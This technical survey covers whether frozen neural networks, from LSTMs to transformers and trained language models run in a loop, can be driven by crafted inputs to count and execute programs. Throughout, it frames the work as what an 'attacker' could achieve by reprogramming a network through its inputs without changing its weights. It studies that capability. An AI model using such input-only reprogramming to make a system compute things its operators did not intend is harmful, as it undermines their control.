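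Training for a counting task does not necessarily remove the leak. Lan and colleagues tried 3,360 combinations of training settings for aⁿbⁿ. Their best network was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it also accepted strings with one b too few. They found that common penalties on large weights favour inexact counters over the exact one. Small weights also matter to an attacker because they make a token of fixed length less likely to saturate a gate.

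The count can also shrink while the network waits. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes a value as trapped in the cell, neither growing nor shrinking, while the input and output gates are closed. This requires a forget gate of exactly 1. If the gate is 0.99, a count of 1 falls below half its original value after 69 holds and is then read as zero.

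### Testing for zero through the output gate

The input for the zero test is the same as "hold", except that it opens the counter cell's output gate. The cell then outputs approximately tanh(c), while the other cells remain almost silent. Without a leak, the outputs are:

| Count | Stored value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 0.999 |

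Zero is easy to tell from every other count. A margin of half a step in the stored value corresponds to an output of 0.44, so outputs between −0.44 and 0.44 should count as zero. Hao's network, whose gates have practically no leak, uses a threshold halfway between the outputs for zero and one. Here that threshold would be 0.37, which corresponds to a stored value of 0.39. If only outputs between −0.37 and 0.37 counted as zero, the test would fail after only 7 additions and 7 subtractions.

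The test affects the next step, because the cell's output feeds back into all the gates. The output always lies between −1 and 1, so the next instruction still works if each of its sums clears the threshold by at least the size of the recurrent weight from the counter cell. An attacker who sees only the network's most likely word may also miss the test's result, because an output of 0.74 may not be enough to change that word.

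Because tanh flattens out, the outputs for counts of 5 and 6 are already 0.99985 and 0.99998. Weiss and colleagues note that this prevents an LSTM from reliably comparing two counters. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) shows that an idealized LSTM can test whether a count is at most 5, but that LSTM has perfectly saturated gates and no tanh on the output. With the inputs described here, an attacker could instead test whether the count is exactly 5 by subtracting 5, testing for zero and adding 5 again.

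Smaller steps would make more counts readable. With a step of 0.01, dividing the output by 0.01 and rounding gives the right count up to 24. But the outputs for zero and one would be only 0.01 apart, so even a small disturbance could make the zero test fail.

Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ from strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Average accuracy was 99.3% when the wrong strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. An experimenter should therefore check that, after long runs of instructions, the test for zero distinguishes zero from one as well as from large counts.

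The attacker can read an exact count through the output gate by repeatedly subtracting one, testing for zero after each subtraction, and noting how many subtractions it takes. The attacker keeps this tally outside the network, so under the conditions for a fair test it can serve only as the final readout. Reading the count this way also empties the counter.

The leak also distorts this readout. With f = 0.99, a count of 8 reads as 7, a count of 20 as 17 and a count of 100 as 49. These figures don't include the leak during the tests. Each test is an extra step, so testing after every subtraction nearly doubles the number of steps over which the count leaks.

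## Combining the operations into a program

Suppose an experimenter has found inputs that add one, subtract one, hold and test for zero in two cells of a frozen network. Elsayed and colleagues expected that an attacker could combine such operations to perform various tasks. The program that empties counter A into counter B is a good test because it takes 3n + 2 steps for a starting number n, and the experimenter has to choose the inputs without knowing n.

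### Choosing the next instruction

The adding program returns to its first line after every "add one to B", but a plain recurrent network cannot make an earlier input arrive again. An outside controller can solve this by reading the result of the zero test and sending the next instruction. The controller then holds the program, and the network supplies only the counters. Three other methods leave less of the work outside the network.

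**Attention over a stored program.** In the 2018 suggestion, the network would move its attention to the part of the input it needed next. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes a transformer that does this kind of lookup. Each pass through the transformer performs one step of a Turing machine. Every position on the tape has a binary number. To move, the transformer adds one to its current position number or subtracts one, then compares the result with the stored position numbers. It scores each position by the number of matching bits and multiplies the scores by 9,999 before turning them into attention weights, so the best match gets nearly all the weight.

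Without this multiplier, the network would read a blend of several instructions. With eight positions numbered in three bits, for example, the right position scores 3 and three others score 2, so the right one would get only 39% of the weight. A frozen network would therefore need very sharp attention as well as a way to calculate positions. An attacker would also have to put the Turing machine's rules in the input, whereas Bates builds them into the weights, which are all set directly from the machine's description.

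The driver can copy each output of the network into its next input without making any decisions. The network then has to output its own next instruction, such as "subtract one from A" if A is above zero and "stop" if it is not. But a network trained on text outputs likely next words, so the attacker needs instructions that the network will produce at the right moments as well as follow.

In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate counter machines by writing out intermediate steps. Earlier proofs assumed a less realistic form of attention. The new proof relies on transformers' ability to count how often a symbol has occurred so far. If a transformer writes one symbol for each operation, a counter's value is its starting value plus the number of additions minus the number of subtractions. The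 transformer can recalculate this value at every step by looking back at what it has written, which an LSTM cannot do.

The theorem also depends on whether the transformers in the proof receive information about relative positions. Without it, they can handle any computable task on a string of identical letters, but they cannot recognise palindromes. Adding it makes them Turing complete for all inputs. Like the older proofs for recurrent networks, this one shows only that suitable weights exist.

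**Flags in the state.** A flag is a stored yes or no. If some instructions act only when a flag is on, the driver can send the same three inputs over and over:

1. Turn the flag on if A is above zero, and off otherwise.
2. If the flag is on, subtract one from A.
3. If the flag is on, add one to B.

With 2 in A and 3 in B, the first pass leaves 1 and 4, the second leaves 0 and 5, and later passes change nothing. A hundred passes, or 300 inputs, are enough for any starting number in A up to 100. The same method works for every counter program. The network records its place in the program with one flag per line, and the driver repeatedly sends the whole list of instructions. Each pass includes the instruction whose turn it is, so a program with L lines needs at most L inputs for each step it executes.

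The difficulty in an LSTM is making a flag strong enough to switch an addition on and off. The flag has to move the sum entering the counter's input gate from −4.6 or below to 4.6 or above, a change of at least 9.2. The attacker's input adds the same amount to the sum whether the flag is on or off, so the flag has to produce the whole change. If the flag cell outputs 0.74 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off, the recurrent weight from the flag to the gate has to be at least 12.4. If the available weights are only 0.5, about 25 cells have to hold the same flag.

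Training can produce something similar, however, as it did in the LSTM for aⁿbaⁿ, whose state controlled whether an *a* counted up or down.

| Method | Work left to the network | Work done by the outside driver |
|---|---|---|
| Outside controller | Holds the counters and reports whether one is zero | Stores the program, keeps its place and sends each instruction |
| Attention over a stored program | Holds the counters and its place, and finds the next instruction | Runs the network again for each step and stores what it can look back at |
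| Outputs fed back | Holds the counters and its place, and outputs the next instruction | Copies each output into the input |
| Flags in the state | Holds the counters and flags, and ignores instructions whose flag is off | Repeats a fixed list |

In all four cases, the driver also has to stop, either at a signal from the network or after a fixed number of steps.

### How errors build up

If each operation fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, then 1,000 operations all succeed with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The adding program reaches 1,000 steps when A starts at 333. For a 99% chance of success over 1,000 operations, the failure rate has to be about 0.00001.

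A frozen network usually makes the same mistakes every time it reads the same inputs, so the experimenter has to vary the starting numbers and the order of the instructions to estimate the failure rate. The rate may also rise during a run if small errors accumulate because the network doesn't remove them between operations.

Networks can remove small errors if they store information in discrete, stable states. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to build such networks for any finite-state machine. Each state of the machine has its own unit, which should be near 1 when the machine is in that state and near 0 otherwise. The current input selects which connections are active. If x is the total signal arriving at a unit, the unit's new value is

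h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2))

where H is the strength of the connections. Suppose H is 8 and each unit's value is the next unit's signal. A weak "on" signal of 0.7 becomes 0.83, then 0.93, then 0.97. A poor "off" signal of 0.3 becomes 0.17, then 0.07, then 0.03. The signals approach two stable fixed points, at about 0.98 and 0.02, so every step repairs some of the damage from earlier steps. If H is below 4, the only fixed point is 0.5, and the difference between "on" and "off" fades away.

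Omlin and Giles tested a machine with 100 states on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made no errors once H exceeded 6.3. They also proved that, with a large enough H, such a network is correct on strings of any length. The result still holds if the other connections have small enough random weights. This is closer to an attacker's situation, since an attacker cannot remove a trained network's other connections.

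A frozen tanh network may contain units that behave in the same way. Dave and colleagues prove that the function tanh(wx + b) can have two stable fixed points, which requires w to be above 1. With w = 2 and b = 0, applying the function repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, approaching about 0.96. Units with a strong positive connection to themselves are therefore good places to look for a flag.

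Ordinary training does not guarantee such stability, and Omlin and Giles note that trained networks tend to get worse on long strings. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) encouraged stability by adding noise during training. Training the networks to answer reliably despite the noise pushed their active units to values near −1 and 1, and the networks' states formed tight clusters. After training on strings of at most about 100 symbols, these networks were still 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols in the two tasks shown. An LSTM trained without the noise started to fail at around 300,000 symbols on one task and much earlier on the other. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández disturbed the state of a noise-trained network, it returned to the right clusters within a few steps.

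### Why a continuous counter cannot repair itself

A counter that stores 3 as 3.0 has no such protection against small errors. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove this for affine updates, in which the new state is Ah + b and only the input determines A and b. For a single counter, "add one" followed by "subtract one" should return every count to where it started. The combined update is also affine, and the only affine function that takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 leaves every number unchanged. So if the counter has drifted from 3 to 3.2, the error of 0.2 remains.

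The theorem applies almost exactly to the LSTM instructions in the previous section, because those inputs close the output gates, which makes the cell's update affine. A leak shrinks errors, but it also shrinks the gaps between counts by the same factor.

New errors then add to the old ones. If every operation adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the count is off by half a step after 500 operations, and rounding gives the wrong number. If the errors are random, with a typical size of 0.001 and an average of zero, they largely cancel, and the typical total reaches half a step only after about 250,000 operations. An experimenter should therefore try to make the average error of each instruction zero.

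Chung and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. One task was to count modulo 6, starting again at 0 after 5. A tanh network and a network whose gates depend on its state both kept at least 90% accuracy at 1,000 steps. None of the affine networks kept that accuracy beyond 400 steps, even with the best settings. On parity, though, several affine networks also reached 1,000 steps, so a network without error correction can still stay accurate long enough for a particular program.

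*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) shows that the additive part of an update can cause a network to fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Howe trained linear recurrent networks on sequences of 32 steps. These networks update their state by reflecting it and by adding a vector that depends on the input. When the task was to track one of five objects through a series of shuffles, the median accuracy was 100% at step 32 but 20% at step 512. Deleting the added vector from the trained networks, without retraining them, raised the median at step 512 to 99%. Across four tasks, this repair worked in 18 of 20 networks that had the minimum number of reflections for their task.

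An attacker cannot delete part of a network, and removing the additive part would also remove a counter of the kind described here, which works by adding a vector. The repair was also unreliable for counting modulo 3, where the median accuracy at step 512 was only 34%, about the same as guessing. Howe attributes this to gradual rotational drift. If each step should turn the state by 120 degrees but turns it by 120.2, the state is halfway to the wrong answer after 300 steps.

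Giving every count its own stable state is one way to get error correction. With Omlin and Giles's method, a counter from 0 to 100 needs 102 units, including one for the network's answer, whereas an LSTM can hold the count in a single cell. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports the same trade-off in networks that had to keep a running total. The error grew throughout a 2,000-step test when the memory was continuous, but when it had broken up into discrete states, a small rounding error appeared at first and the long-term error stayed bounded.

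A program can also remove some errors by resetting a counter. When the zero test shows that A is empty, an input that closes A's forget and input gates sets it to almost exactly zero. In the adding program, this corrects A before its next use but doesn't correct B, which holds the answer.

### Packing several counters into one

A program may need many counters even though Minsky's theorem shows that two can simulate any number of them, because the simulation quickly requires counts too large for a counter that saturates near 100. If 2^a × 3^b × 5^c stands for three counters, the counts 3, 2 and 1 become 360, and three counts of 10 become 30^10, or about 6 × 10¹⁴.

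Only 34 combinations of a, b and c give a number of 100 or less. A counter that stops at 100 can hold three packed counters only if none of them has to go above 1, since three counts of 1 give 30 and three counts of 2 give 900. Even an ideal counter in 32-bit arithmetic, which stops at 16,777,216, can hold three packed counters only up to 4 each.

Packing also requires many more operations. To add one to c when the packed number is 360, the machine has to multiply that number by 5, which takes 360 subtractions, 1,800 additions and 361 zero tests. If each operation fails with probability 0.001, the chance that all of them succeed is about 8%. If all three counts were 10, adding one to c would take more than a century at a million operations per second.

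Using a separate cell for each counter works much better. Every instruction then has to change one counter and hold the others, which adds three conditions per counter to the calculation in the previous section. In the 64-cell LSTM with 87 free input numbers, k counters require 64 + 3k conditions. If all of these conditions are independent, the network can have up to seven counters.

Separate counters still make a poor general memory. A counter machine can store a string of binary digits as a single number, but n digits have 2^n possible values, so a counter that stops at 100 can hold only six binary digits. Such a network could realistically add numbers below 100, but not process a page of text in its counters.

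### The finite-state limit and outside memory

A network of fixed size and precision is a finite-state machine, however its counters are arranged. Three counters that each run from 0 to 100 have 1,030,301 combinations of values, and a program with L lines has L times as many states. That is enough for many useful programs, but better inputs cannot make the number of states unlimited.

Zubić and colleagues illustrate the limit with a network that reads two strings of n binary digits, one after the other, and tests whether they are identical. If two different first strings left the network in the same state, it would give the same answer for both when the second string matched only one of them, so one answer would be wrong. The network therefore needs at least 2^n states. Three counters that each go up to 100 have enough combinations for strings of at most 19 digits.

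Feeding outputs back gives a plain recurrent network more time but no real increase in memory. After the original input ends, each step depends only on the hidden state and the last output. There are finitely many combinations of the two, so the network must eventually stop or repeat itself. A transformer that can attend to all its earlier output does gain memory, because the growing text serves as memory.

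Bates compares seven ways of simulating Turing machines with neural networks. In each one, the memory for a longer computation has to come from greater numerical precision, larger vectors or a longer stretch of text that the network can look back at.

Outside tools help only if they provide this kind of growing memory. Zubić and colleagues prove that a tool with a fixed number of internal states can be replaced by a slightly larger network. For example, a tool with 1,024 states can be replaced by about ten extra bits of hidden state. The tool must also process its input one symbol at a time with a fixed set of rules. Otherwise, even a tool with one bit of memory could start with the answer to an arbitrarily hard question, just as an input map could do the counting before the network received any input.

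Zubić and colleagues prove that a finite-state network can carry out any computation if it can read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, moving one place left or right at a time. With this tape, a single fixed network can compare two strings of any length. One linear recurrent layer is enough if its matrices depend on the symbol it has just read. These results apply to networks with specially chosen weights, and Zubić and colleagues do not claim that training would find them.

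In their construction, the network holds the program and the tape holds the data. In an experiment with a frozen counter and an outside controller, the controller holds the program and the network holds the data. Giving that controller an unlimited tape would make the whole system Turing complete, but the controller and tape would already be Turing complete without the network.

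## Networks built or trained to read a program from their input

An attacker has to use a trained network's weights as they are. Several researchers have instead built or trained networks that can be reprogrammed through their inputs. This work shows what a programmable network needs, and a few of the results apply to language models that companies trained for ordinary use.

### Early programmable networks

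Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*, showed that a recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed. The network's state holds the numbers that a learning rule would normally adjust as weights, and the fixed weights carry out the rule. For example, if a network should output w times x, where x is the input and w must be learned, the state can store w. Examples that arrive as inputs then adjust w, which changes the network's response to x. Only the inputs differ from one task to the next, but somebody first has to find weights that multiply w by x and update w correctly.

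In *A Programmer–Interpreter Neural Network Architecture for Prefrontal Cognitive Control*, Donnarumma, Prevete and colleagues (2015) used multiplication to let one network imitate others. Their interpreter network has fixed weights. Each programmable connection is replaced by a small subnetwork that multiplies the signal by a second input, so setting that input to 0.7 imitates a connection of strength 0.7. Another network, the programmer, supplies these inputs. Here too only the inputs change, but the method depends on the multiplying subnetworks. An LSTM's gates also multiply signals, but an attacker cannot add one wherever it would be useful.

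Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, put the program in the output weights. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed internal connections, whose user chooses only how to combine the state into an output. The state r follows

(1/γ) dr/dt = −r + g(Ar + Bx + d)

where x is the input, g is a sigmoid-shaped function and γ sets the speed. The output is Wr. Kim and Bassett approximated r by polynomials in the inputs and their rates of change. They could calculate the coefficients from A, B and d, so they could solve for a W that produced the function they wanted, without any training data. A single W let the network add two matrices, subtract them, or multiply them in two different ways, depending on two constant inputs. The error was typically 1% or less.

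They also fed the output back into the network as its input. Substituting Wr for x turns Ar + Bx into (A + BW)r, so choosing W has the same effect as changing the recurrent weights. With this feedback they programmed logic gates, a one-bit memory made of two gates, and a version of the video game Pong. The constant inputs only select among functions that W already provides. An attacker who could read a frozen network's whole state might try the same method from outside, but the attacker's equipment would have to multiply the state by a matrix at every step, which is much more computation than a fair test allows an outside controller.

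A constant input can have a larger effect in a network trained to respond to it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*, trained recurrent networks on several tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. Besides the stimuli, the networks received a constant input that identified the task. The networks reused the same dynamics wherever tasks had a part in common. For example, they used the same ring of stable states to store an angle in several tasks that required remembering one.

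This constant input only shifts the biases, as would an offset that an attacker might add to every input. In these nonlinear networks, that shift was enough to select a different computation, even though every task used the same weights. But training had adjusted the weights and the effects of the task inputs together, so the experiment shows that such switches can exist, but not that a network trained on a single task has any.

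### A programming language for recurrent networks

In *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, Petrov, Lamb and colleagues (2024) proved that a single recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate every function in a large class, given a suitable prompt for each. They did so by constructing such networks, which they call universal in-context approximators.

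Choosing the weights by hand would have been slow and error-prone, so they created a programming language, Linear State Recurrent Language (LSRL), and a compiler that turns its programs into weights. A program describes what the network does with one item of the sequence, and the network repeats this for every item. LSRL has six operations:

- **Input** reads the current item.
- **Lin** computes weighted sums and adds constants.
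- **ReLU** replaces negative numbers with 0.
- **LinState** updates a stored vector by the rule s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t + b.
- **Concat** joins two vectors into one.
- **Multi** multiplies two vectors entry by entry, which only networks with gates can do.

LinState is the only operation that carries information from one item to the next. When A and B are both 1 and the input is always 1, its rule becomes s_t = s_{t−1} + 1, which is a counter without a leak.

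One of their example programs uses two counters to report whether a string has contained more 1s than 0s so far. One counter adds the input x, and the other adds 1 − x. The program subtracts the count of 0s from the count of 1s and applies a step function made of two ReLUs:

step(z) = ReLU(μz) − μ ReLU(z − 1/μ)

With μ = 10, the step function is 0 when z ≤ 0 and 1 when z ≥ 0.1. The difference between two counts is a whole number, so the output is always exactly 0 or 1. For the string 0110, the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

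This small network has much of what an attacker would look for in a frozen network. The symbol 1 adds one to a counter regardless of the count, and the output depends on a comparison between counts. But the compiler achieved this by setting a recurrent weight to exactly 1.

LSRL also makes explicit that a linear recurrent layer's state, which it calls a LinState, cannot be updated in a way that depends nonlinearly on its own earlier value. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a state that should return to zero once it exceeds 5, which LSRL cannot express. A LinState also cannot directly carry out Minsky's instruction "subtract one, or go elsewhere if the counter is zero", because whether to subtract depends on the count. Later layers can use the result of a zero test, but they cannot send it back to the counter. An LSTM doesn't have this restriction, since its output feeds back into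 its gates.

Networks with ReLU in the recurrent update can run the same programs if they store each number as a positive part and a negative part. For example, −3 becomes the pair 0 and 3. Neither part is ever negative, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Petrov and colleagues also show how to rewrite their gated networks as LSTMs, GRUs and layers of Griffin, a recent language-model design. Their analysis assumes a ReLU in the recurrent update, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Weiss and colleagues that an ordinary GRU, which uses tanh, cannot count without limit at finite precision.

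### Looking up the answer in the prompt

To evaluate a function, the network first reads the query, which is the point at which to evaluate it, and then a prompt that describes the function. People often give language models the instructions first, but the order matters here because the network's state has a fixed size. If the network read the prompt first, it would have to compress the whole function into its state, and beyond some length a longer prompt would not improve the answer. The query always has the same length, so the network can store it exactly and then compare it with a prompt of any length.

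For a continuous function of d numbers between 0 and 1, the prompt divides the space of possible queries into a grid of cells. Each prompt item gives the width of the cells, the lower corner of one cell, and the function's value at the centre of that cell. For every item it reads, the network does the following:

1. It adds one to a counter.
2. If the counter is at 1, it stores the item as the query.
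3. If the counter is above 1, it checks whether the query lies in the cell that the item describes.
4. If so, it adds the cell's value to a running answer. Otherwise it adds zero.

Suppose the function is q², the cells are 0.25 wide and the query is 0.6:

| Item read | Counter | Stored query | Running answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cell from 0 to 0.25, value 0.016 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
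| Cell from 0.25 to 0.5, value 0.141 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cell from 0.5 to 0.75, value 0.391 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.391 |
| Cell from 0.75 to 1, value 0.766 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.391 |

The correct value is 0.36, so the error is about 0.03.

Smaller cells reduce the error but require a longer prompt. In a cell of width δ, no point is farther than δ√d/2 from the centre. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most Lδ√d/2. Keeping it within ε therefore requires cells of width 2ε/(L√d), and the number of prompt items is about

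N = (L√d / (2ε))^d

which grows in proportion to ε^(−d). With L = 1 and an error of at most 0.01, a function of one number needs 50 items, a function of two needs about 5,000, and a function of three about 650,000. A function of ten numbers would need about 10²² items.

Petrov and colleagues say that no better growth rate is possible without further assumptions about the function. The best earlier result for transformers used a much longer prompt, whose length grows as ε^(−28) for a function of one number. That figure is only an upper bound from one proof, so it doesn't show that transformers need longer prompts.

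For text, the network looks up a key instead of a cell. In the paper's example, every key is the first three letters of a country's name and every value is the first three letters of its capital. The network reads the query CAN and then a prompt that starts AUSVIEBULSOFCANOTT and continues with DENCOP and ENGLON. It compares each key with the stored query, letter by letter. When all three letters match, it copies the next three letters into its state, so its last three outputs are OTT. The N in DEN also matches the third letter of CAN, but the network doesn't copy the letters after DEN because the first two letters differ.

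The network has to track whether the current letter belongs to a key or a value, and its place within that key or value. A ReLU layer cannot calculate this from a counter that keeps growing, because that would require finding the remainder of an arbitrarily large number. The program therefore stores the position as an angle. With three-letter keys and values, a pair of stored numbers rotates by a sixth of a circle at each letter and returns to its starting point after six letters.

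In both programs, the prompt is a lookup table. The weights contain a general method for searching the table, but everything specific to the function is in the prompt. A fair counting test has to rule out this kind of table. If the prompt covers only part of the grid and the query falls outside that part, the running answer stays at zero. A complete table for all three-letter strings would have 17,576 keys and be more than 100,000 letters long.

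The prompt cannot contain a loop either. The network reads each item once, in order, so the number of steps depends only on the length of the query and the prompt. So no fixed prompt of this kind can run the adding program, which takes more steps when the number in counter A is larger. The length of the query is also built into the weights. This makes a universal in-context approximator much weaker than a Turing-complete machine, which can run one program on inputs of any length.

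### Why the version without gates breaks

Both programs depend on choices such as "if the counter is at 1, store this item". Let c be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and let the result be t in the first case and f in the second. Without gates, LSRL builds the choice from four ReLUs:

ReLU(f − λc) + ReLU(t − λ(1 − c)) − ReLU(−f − λc) − ReLU(−t − λ(1 − c))

The constant λ must be larger than any value that t or f can take. If c is 0, subtracting λ makes both terms with t negative, so the ReLUs turn them into 0. The remaining terms, ReLU(f) − ReLU(−f), equal f. If c is 1, the terms with f become 0 and the result is t.

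This works only if c is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose λ is 1,000, f is 0.5, and rounding has turned c from 0 into 0.001. Then λc is 1, which makes both terms with f negative. The terms with t are still negative, so the result is 0 instead of 0.5.

A network with gates can calculate the choice by multiplication:

c × t + (1 − c) × f

If t is 0.2 and c is again 0.001, this gives 0.4997. A small error in c now causes only a small error in the result.

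Petrov and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They had little trouble running their programs one operation at a time, but compiling them introduced small errors, because the compiler has to merge a program's branches into a single chain of layers. Without gates, the compiled dictionary program got most tokens wrong even with no noise added to the weights, though it was always right when run with exact symbolic arithmetic.

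They then added random noise to the nonzero weights and compared five ways of building the choice, using 25 continuous functions and 25 dictionaries. Leaving out ReLU terms that a program never uses made the version without gates more robust. The versions that used multiplication were the most robust.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that training is more likely to produce this ability in networks with gates. This is plausible, because training rarely sets a weight to an exact value, but they did not test it by training networks, and all their weights came from the compiler. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their theory whether a particular network is a universal in-context approximator, which is what an attacker would need to know.

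Another limitation is that they allow the matrix A in a LinState to be any matrix, while many recent linear networks require it to be diagonal. They expect their results to carry over because the compiled matrices are mostly zeros and often diagonal. The rotating counter is an exception, because turning by a sixth of a circle requires complex eigenvalues, which a real diagonal matrix such as Mamba's cannot have. A Mamba layer would have to track its position in some other way.

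### Transformers constructed to run a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a transformer whose prompt can contain loops. They proved that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt for that function. The prompt does not depend on the input, which can have any length.

The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions can move to the next cell on either side, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit, or stop. Because a program can have any number of instructions but the transformer's vocabulary has only 23 tokens, the prompt encodes each jump as a distance. For example, a jump to the fourth instruction ahead includes four plus signs.

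The transformer writes down each instruction as it executes it and whether it took each jump. It does not store the tapes. To find the content of the current cell, it adds up the moves in this record to get its position, then searches the record for what it wrote there. The proof by Jiang and colleagues similarly uses a transformer that recalculates its counters from earlier output.

These calculations need more precision as the run gets longer. The transformer represents a running total S by the direction of the vector (S, 1) and compares totals by comparing directions. The directions for 64 and 65 are so close that their similarity score rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the score for a perfect match. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic in the main proof, but they also show that the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the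 running time.

They rule out three trivial explanations, which correspond closely to the ways a network can give right answers without counting:

- **The transformer has memorised every function.** This is impossible because there are infinitely many functions and the transformer is finite.
- **The prompt is a table of answers.** This is impossible because the prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs.
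- **The input map or the readout does the work.** Both run in time proportional to the length of what they convert, and many functions take longer than that to compute.

The result is therefore much more than a lookup table. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, as Petrov and colleagues did, and did not test a trained model.

*In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026) proves a related result for transformers with ordinary softmax attention, rather than the simplified form Qiu and colleagues used, in which all the attention goes to the best match. One fixed transformer approximates a broad class of continuous functions on sequences, and the prompt determines which function. Prompts for simple subprograms can also make the same transformer carry out a combination of them. According to *DeepThink* (2026), the weights are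 fixed only after the class of functions, the accuracy and the maximum length of the combinations are chosen, so a longer combination or a more accurate answer may need a different transformer.

In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) put the program in the vectors that represent the input. For transformers made only of attention layers, they proved that one fixed transformer can exactly reproduce any other with the same number of layers and attention heads, if each input vector is first multiplied by a matrix that encodes the other transformer's weights. The fixed transformer's own weights are all 0 or 1 and select the right parts of the encoded vectors at each layer.

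To reproduce transformers with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, 64 numbers per head and 768 numbers per token, the construction uses encoded vectors with about 8 × 10¹⁵ numbers per token. With one head per layer, it would need only 9,984. Liu and colleagues prove that any construction that copies the attention patterns of a 12-layer, 12-head transformer needs at least about three million numbers per token. An attacker who can only send text cannot choose the encoded vectors.

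This kind of universality does not depend on training, since Liu and colleagues and *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) prove similar results for transformers with random weights.

### Trained language models run in a loop

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) looked for a prompt that would make gemini-1.5-pro-001, a model Google had already trained and released, act as a universal computer. They left the model's weights unchanged.

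They used a simple model of computation called a Lag system, which consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. In their version, each step looks at the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two new symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Three rules are enough to make a counter that goes up by one on each pass through the string:

- 11 adds 1
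- 1# adds 1
- #1 adds 1#

The string 11#, which stands for 2, becomes 1#1, then #11, then 111#, which stands for 3. The string grows because the last rule adds two symbols while the step deletes only one.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. They wrote a system prompt, a text placed before every request, that contained all the rules. An outside program sent the model this prompt and the first two symbols of the string, added the model's reply to the end of the string, moved one symbol forward and repeated the process. The model always chose its most likely output, and the researchers fixed all random seeds.

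They checked the model's reply to each of the 2,027 pairs, and every reply was correct. Each request contains only the prompt and one of these pairs, so a run of any length will be correct as long as the model always gives the same reply to the same request. Errors cannot build up as they do in a continuous counter, because every reply consists of discrete symbols.

The process is far too slow to be useful. Each symbol's replacement depends on that symbol and the one to its right, so information passes easily to the left but not to the right. For a string of n symbols, moving the simulated tape head one place to the left takes 2n requests to the model, while moving it one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n, or 980,400 requests when n is 100.

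The experiment also shows little about what a network can hold in its state, because the outside program stores the string that serves as the computer's memory, and the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Its task is to look up a pair of symbols in a table of 2,027 entries, much as the network constructed by Petrov and colleagues looks up a key. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same kind of loop can simulate any computer with a 4-gram model, which is a table of the symbols that follow each group of three. Universality therefore comes largely from the loop and the unlimited string.

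Only 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols, but if every rule added one, the string would always keep its original length and the system could not be universal. In a counting experiment, an outside program that stored a growing string would itself keep the count, so this setup would fail a fair test of counting inside the network.

The experiment does show that a prompt can make a trained model follow a long, arbitrary table without error. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated it with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct and a smaller Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Again the model applied every rule correctly. Anyone can download this model's weights, so other researchers can repeat the check.

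Lewandowski and colleagues found their prompt by an automated search that started from a description of the task in ordinary language and used the rules the model had got wrong as feedback for the next attempt. They were searching for an input program for a frozen network, by trial and error on text instead of by gradient descent. Llama 4 had already been trained to follow written instructions, an advantage that an attacker on an ordinary LSTM would lack. They argue that training mainly makes a model easier to program. They also ran the rules on untrained networks, including recurrent ones, but had to train an encoder and a decoder to translate the symbols.

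Checking every case is possible only because each request is so short. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four trained models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2) on a harder task, simulating 116 randomly generated Turing machines. The prompt explained how to carry out one step of any such machine in seven stages, then gave the rules and starting tape of a particular one. After each step, the model had to write out the entire tape. An outside program compared it with the correct tape and stopped the run at the first mistake.

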